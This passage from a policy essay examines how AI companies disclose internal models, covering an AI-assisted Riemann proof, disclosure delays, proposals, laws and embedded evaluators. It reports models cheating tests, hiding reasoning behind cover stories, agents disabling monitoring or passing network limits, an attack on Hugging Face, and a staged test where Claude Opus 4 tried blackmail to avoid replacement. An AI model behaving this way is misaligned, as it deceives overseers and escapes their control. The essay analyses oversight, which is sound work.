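The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) adds that records kept by MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland also cover the generalised version that Alpöge claimed. Very little doubt remains that the proof is valid.

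International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that no journal had published a version people could read, and that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said nobody yet fully understood the argument. The Clay institute had not decided whether to award its prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, noted that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

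The Lean check also cannot confirm most of what a citizen might want to know about the model, including how much of the work Claude did and what else the model is good at. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's view that the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including the work of improving AI. That is an inference from one result. A model that can prove theorems may be much worse at tasks where a computer cannot check the answer, but only people with access to the model can find out whether it is.

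The result also surprised forecasters. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for a proof was in the 2040s in July and about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz warns that many forecasters rarely update their entries, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. They had some notice, since Anthropic said in August that it was working on the hypothesis with Claude. But according to ETV Bharat, the company also said it did not expect the methods to lead to a proof.

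### The debate inside the companies

Four days after the Riemann announcement, Mills reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 2026) that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. Her sources said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than anything they sold and were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models.

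The sources described two problems. Models rewarded for passing tests also get better at cheating on them, sometimes by getting around safety rules. Researchers used to catch this cheating by having models write out their reasoning, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a "cover story". If that is right, a company can honestly publish everything it knows about a model and still mislead people.

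Mills relied on more than two dozen people and named none of them. That is a lot of sources for a news story but few compared with the thousands of people who work at the two companies, and worried staff may be more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Some of her sources on the debate worked outside the companies. The headline calls the models too powerful "to ever release", which goes further than the article, where some insiders expect a fix. Anthropic's alignment lead gave the general worry some on-the-record support in September, writing that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

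In the replies Mills reports, neither company disputed that the stronger models exist. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

One proposal is for AI companies to reserve future frontier models for internal use and sell the public narrower products, for instance for science or business. Anthropic replied with a good objection to relying on this for safety, and the attack on Hugging Face supports that objection, since according to Mills the models responsible were unreleased. The proposal would also make it harder to judge a company's motives, because outsiders could not easily tell whether it was withholding a model because the model was dangerous or to keep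 an advantage over everyone else.

Politicians reacted within hours. According to International Business Times, Representative Greg Casar said Americans should hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to put off action until the following year. Unwire.hk noted that the debates did not amount to a formal decision by either company to stop developing or releasing models.

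### How long the delays were

In the table, "by" marks the latest possible date when the exact date is unclear. All dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

| Case | Existed or happened | Insiders knew | Public learned | How | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | By 14 February 2019 | By 14 February 2019 | 14 February 2019 | Company's choice | Start unclear; 264 more days to full release |
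| Claude Mythos Preview | By late March | By late March | Late March; system card in April | Leak, then company's choice | Start unclear |
| Breaches in Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Company's disclosure | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Medicare portal access | 18 June | By 10 September | By 25 September | Company's disclosure | 84 days to the government, up to 99 to the public |
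| Hugging Face breach | From 11 July | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 20 July | 16 July; detailed reports on 26 August | Victim's report, then company and outside reports | 5 days; 46 to the detailed reports |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August | By 7 August | 7 August | Company's choice | Start unclear; 27 more days to first release |
| OpenAI's mathematical model | By September | By September | September; 722 manuscripts on 6 October | Company's choice | Start unclear; unreleased on 24 November |
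| Agent passing network limits | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | Company's disclosure | Up to 5 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September | By 28 September | 28 September | Newspaper report | Start unclear |
| Riemann proof | 15 November | 15 November | 20 November | Employee's choice | 5 days |
| Claude version behind the proof | By 15 November | By 15 November | By 24 November | Press report | Up to 9 days after the proof |

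Kokotajlo's guess is about new capabilities, not accidents, so only some of these cases bear on it. For the models, the table mostly shows when the public learned of a capability, but not when the model first had it. If Mythos first had its unusual cyber abilities at Christmas, the gap before the leak was three months, the bottom of his range, but if they appeared in early March, it was about three weeks. A company could settle this by publishing when its own tests first detected an ability.

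The five days in the Riemann case may not contradict his figure of three months, because they are counted from the discovery of the proof, and the model's ability to help find it must be older. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October. If he used the same version of Claude throughout, the model had existed for at least 45 days when he announced the result, and perhaps for much longer. Its abilities may also have surprised Anthropic, given what the company had said in August. Even insiders can learn of a capability late, because it can exist for some time before anyone thinks of the question that would reveal it.

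The GPT-2 figure of 264 days falls just inside Kokotajlo's range, but it measures the time between an announcement and full access. Kokotajlo was asking how long people go without knowing that a capability exists.

Medicare and the Riemann proof suggest that companies publicise triumphs within days and accidents after months, but the incident of 20 September came out as quickly as the proof did. The table also leaves out any model whose existence is still a deep secret. If a company has kept one secret since the spring, the delay is already within Kokotajlo's range and still growing.

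## What should be disclosed, to whom and when?

A company that wanted to shorten these delays would have to decide what to reveal, to whom and when. For example, it could give a regulator its test results immediately, publish a summary in three months and never release the model's weights. People who argue about whether a company should be "open" can misunderstand each other if one means releasing the weights and the other means publishing a summary.

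### The astronomers' plan

Astronomers have already settled what to disclose, to whom and when if they find evidence of alien technology, which nobody has yet done. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) covers such evidence, including artificial radio signals. The first version dates from 1989, and the Academy (2026) reports that more than 350 researchers took part in the latest revision.

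An astronomer who picks up a possible signal from extraterrestrial intelligence should try to confirm it before she announces anything. Ideally, other organisations observe it with different instruments, so she has to tell some of her peers early. She does not have to tell the public about these checks, though she may need to say something if rumours spread. Once the investigators agree that the signal is real, she should report it promptly and fully to the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Nobody should reply until there have been international consultations on whether to reply and what to say.

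Anyone can read this plan before there is a signal to hide, so people who dislike the period of quiet checking can object now. This is a kind of second-order publicity, meaning that the policy on secrecy is itself public.

Checking before announcing suits astronomy because the delay does other people very little harm. The discoverer gains no power over anyone while her colleagues check the signal, and they don't need her permission to observe it. A company, however, may be using its new model while it checks what the model can do, and nobody else can test an unreleased model without the company's permission. If the company had no duty to speak until it had finished checking, it could stay silent for as long as it liked by running more tests.

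AI companies might learn more from the rule about replies, which separates finding something from acting on it. The equivalent for a company would be not to use a newly dangerous model in its own research until outsiders have had a say.

### Three proposals for AI companies

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed list. Its definition of internal deployment covers any model a company uses for sensitive work, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use it too. Stix and colleagues' definition covers only systems that nobody outside the company can use. Under a rule with that definition, a company might escape reporting by selling its research model to a single customer.

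Charnock and colleagues divide the information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. For each, they ask what harm disclosure could do and how to avoid it.

On capabilities, a company would report how its internal models differ from its public ones, how the internal models score on a few benchmarks of programming and AI research, and what share of the computing used to run models internally goes to that work. Competitors might infer from a sudden rise in that share that the company was automating its research, and hurry to do the same. To reduce this risk, the company could publish a rough summary or give the figures only to regulators and auditors. Other commercially sensitive facts, such as which family a new model belongs to, could go to regulators and auditors first and to the public after a short delay.

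Usage means the jobs the models do and how closely people watch them. A company would say whether its models typically work for seconds or for days without human direction, and what proportion of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews. A detailed answer could show competitors how the company organises its work, so the public would get an outline and trusted outsiders would get the details. Charnock and colleagues admit that, even with this arrangement, a company would find it embarrassing to report that nobody checks most of the changes.

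Safety mitigations are harder to publish because a thief or a misaligned model could use a description of the monitoring to evade it. Publishing how a company trains a model to behave well is less risky, since this generally won't help an attacker. Companies can share the details of their monitoring with reviewers through secure channels, and there is some evidence that this is useful. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

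Governance covers who may use the models, which uses the company forbids, and what it will do if a model behaves in worrying ways. A company that must publish every fault in its procedures may stop looking for them. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidential reviews to address this, though the public would then learn less about the companies with the worst procedures.

One proposal is for a company to report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of its models changes significantly. Reporting only in system cards would be simpler, but a system card normally accompanies a release, so a model used only inside the company might never appear in one.

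The plan's main weakness is that outsiders would find it hard to check such a report. Charnock and colleagues concede this but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later use the written record against them. That seems optimistic if no outsider will see a company's evidence.

Stix and colleagues propose giving a lot of information to a few people. Before a company started using a highly advanced system internally, it would write a system card for the staff who would use it and for selected government agencies. Sometimes the agencies would also get the system's safety case. The company and the government would agree in advance on emergency steps to take if an incident undermined the safety case.

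The general public would be told only the outline, such as which safety practices the company follows and who sits on the board that oversees internal use. Stix and colleagues fear that more detail would encourage a race. They also suggest that companies could receive better security or access to energy in return for keeping the government informed. That might persuade companies to take part, but it would also give officials a stake in the project. Kokotajlo fears that a few executives and officials will decide everything between them, and this proposal might not prevent that.

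His own proposal, in the AI Futures Project post, would take effect once a company's models reached a certain score on agreed benchmarks. The company would then publish its best internal results on every important ability and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using. It would also publish its safety case, keep it up to date and invite comments, and employees could criticise it in public without anyone vetting what they wrote.

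Kokotajlo thinks disclosure would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the company's claims. He accepts that some dangerous people would learn things sooner. He also accepts that the same few executives would still make the decisions, but they would at least have heard from people who did not work for them.

These writers agree on much of what should be disclosed, including test results and a description of the safeguards, but not on who should see it. If a company's best model suddenly became twice as good at AI research, Kokotajlo would put the score on a public leaderboard. Stix and colleagues would tell the agency and the staff, while citizens would know only that a board existed to handle such cases.

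### What the law requires

According to Charnock and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. Every quarter, they must also send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

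New York's RAISE Act similarly requires confidential quarterly summaries and a framework that covers internal use. WXXI News reported in October that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks for a report on each model, including how the company uses it to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Companies have 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on how bad it is. Charnock and colleagues name the EU's AI Office as one of the regulators that could receive the more detailed, private reports they propose.

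A regulator in California or Europe may therefore learn much that voters do not. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what a company should make public about its internal models. The short deadlines apply only to incidents. If a company finds that its model could hack into a power station, but the model has not tried, there may be no incident to report, and the company can wait to report the finding in its next quarterly summary.

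Employees can sometimes fill such gaps. Stix and colleagues want an independent organisation to run an anonymous reporting platform, and they want penalties for companies that retaliate against whistleblowers, including by reassigning or harassing them. When they wrote in 2025, the bill that became SB 53 was one of several attempts to legally protect AI whistleblowers.

A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows how hard it can be to say who is a whistleblower. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni, who had helped write *AI Behind Closed Doors*, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.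 A law that protects reports to a regulator may not cover conversations with an evaluator the company invited in.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could watch a model being trained and talk to the people responsible for it, which someone testing a finished product cannot do.

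Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR researchers received company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customers' data, legally privileged matters and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can redact a few categories of information defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

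Only METR has these terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, see less and need approval before they publish.

The right to publish was evidently hard to win. When METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. A Reuters story in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, cites people who said OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports.

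Anthropic compares its system to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Banks don't choose their examiners, but Anthropic chose METR. It also chose Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture already had a business partnership with Anthropic, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter.

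OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, METR is studying misbehaviour in one large training run, Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests of how its models behave, and Goodfire is analysing what happens inside the models. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but thinks they give much less access than Sam Altman had promised. The projects are short, and none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

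The terms for talking to staff are especially restrictive. Suppose an engineer tells someone from Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The secret would then be shallow, because readers would know that something was missing, but not whether it was a week without monitoring or something trivial.

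The engineer might also never get to speak. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

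### The training figures

Six days later, OpenAI published something that everyone could read. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed how well successive models predict text they have not seen. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ to the one that came second, and so on up to N tokens, then:

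log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's own computer code, and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.99 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. At about 0.76, or 2.1 tokens, a model began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further major abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be.

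Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will exceed until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models. He says the decision to publish took some thought, because competitors can see from the figures where OpenAI stands.

A single number suits this purpose because outsiders can learn from it roughly how far a company has got without learning how to follow. But the score measures only the first stage of training, and teaching a model to reason step by step can make it far more capable without improving the score. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same, though they are nearly three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of the progress made in that time.

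Companies' scores are also difficult to compare. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) reports that Microsoft responded with a score of 0.819 for one of its models, measured on the same data. But according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's head of AI said different companies' scores are not directly comparable, and Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a date.

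### One dangerous ability, day by day

Suppose a company discovers in a sealed test that its newest internal model can break into the software that runs water treatment plants. The model has not harmed anyone. The table shows how the company could disclose this in stages, drawing on all these proposals.

| Who learns | Day 1 | Day 15 | Day 90 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who use the model | What it can do, and which uses the company has banned | New safeguards | The auditors' criticisms | Whether the company will keep using it |
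| Regulator | A brief warning | Test results and safety case | Progress on repairs, and any incidents | Any request for more secrecy, which it can refuse |
| Auditors | The raw results, with access to the model | Whether their own tests confirm the result | How well the safeguards work | Whether the repairs work |
| Allied governments | Nothing yet | The confirmed result, and the flaws that affect their plants | Progress on repairs | The full report |
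| Public | Nothing yet | That the model exists, what kind of ability it has, and the date of the next report | Test scores, safeguards in outline and the auditors' findings | The repaired flaws, and reasons for anything still secret |

The company should also tell the software's maker on the first day, because the maker has to write the repairs. The fortnight before the public notice serves the same purpose as the astronomers' checks, but it has a fixed end. If the auditors cannot repeat the result by then, the company can say so in the notice. It should draft the notice on the first day, in case the news leaks early.

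Allied governments can help find weaknesses as well as receive warnings. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with an American and a British testing body. The American body found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with another method to produce an attack that worked about half the time. An allied agency with similar skill might find a weakness in a water plant that the company had missed.

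Stix and colleagues would probably object to the notice on day 15, because it tells competitors and criminals that such a model exists. The notice can reduce that risk by mentioning cyberattacks but not water. Kokotajlo would want the scores published sooner and thousands of researchers to test the model. It seems wiser to repair the software before so many people can use a model that could help someone poison a town, but that reason for waiting ends once the repairs are made.

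For some abilities there is nothing to repair. If the company had instead found that its model could do most of its AI research, staying silent for three months would mainly extend its lead by three months. In that case, the public should hear about the ability itself on day 15, along with the scores.

The laws alone would fill much less of the table. California might hear about the water plants in the next quarterly summary, up to about three months later. Auditors and allied governments would depend on voluntary agreements for their information. If the company never released the model, the public might know nothing about it on day 180.

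### The penalty for candour

A company that publishes such reports may get worse headlines than one that publishes nothing, or that never ran the tests and so has nothing to publish. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against its use in developing weapons. CNBC's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures* reports that this was a precaution, since the company had not yet determined whether the model was dangerous enough to require them. Many news sites led with a staged test, described in the model's system card, in which the model tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it.

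Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticized the launch on different grounds. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third, and the article argued that the company had dropped this promise. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024, and that the current version did say which abilities would call for the fourth level. Obsolete could check the promise because Anthropic publishes its old policies as well as the current one. The check was uncomfortable for the company, but published promises are of little use without such checks.

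Candour can also create legal risks. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging a public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) explains that part of his case rests on OpenAI's own reports, including one that its internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. OpenAI complained that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Another company's lawyers might conclude that keeping fewer written records is safer.

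But Bonta is also suing over what OpenAI did not disclose. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports his claims that there were at least 80 incidents and that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, OpenAI chose what to publish and withheld the details from the official who asked for them, and it might have avoided part of the lawsuit by answering more fully.

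The most direct way to reduce the penalty is to require the same disclosures from everyone. If every developer had to run the blackmail test and publish the result, readers could see whether Claude Opus 4 was unusual. Charnock and colleagues mention a step in this direction. For one report, METR was able to examine the strongest internal models of four developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Outside auditors who choose their own tests would also help, because a company could no longer avoid bad results by not testing for them.

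Regulators could also treat a problem that a company reports promptly more leniently than one they discover themselves. Confidential reporting would spare companies any bad publicity, but it would leave the public less informed, so it makes sense only for a fixed period, such as the first two weeks in the water plant example.

Sometimes candour brings praise instead. Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for its perplexity figures and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Microsoft replied with a score of its own, which suggests that one company's openness can encourage another's. But a good score is also good publicity, unlike a report that a company's monitoring failed, so companies will probably publish their failures regularly only if the law requires it.
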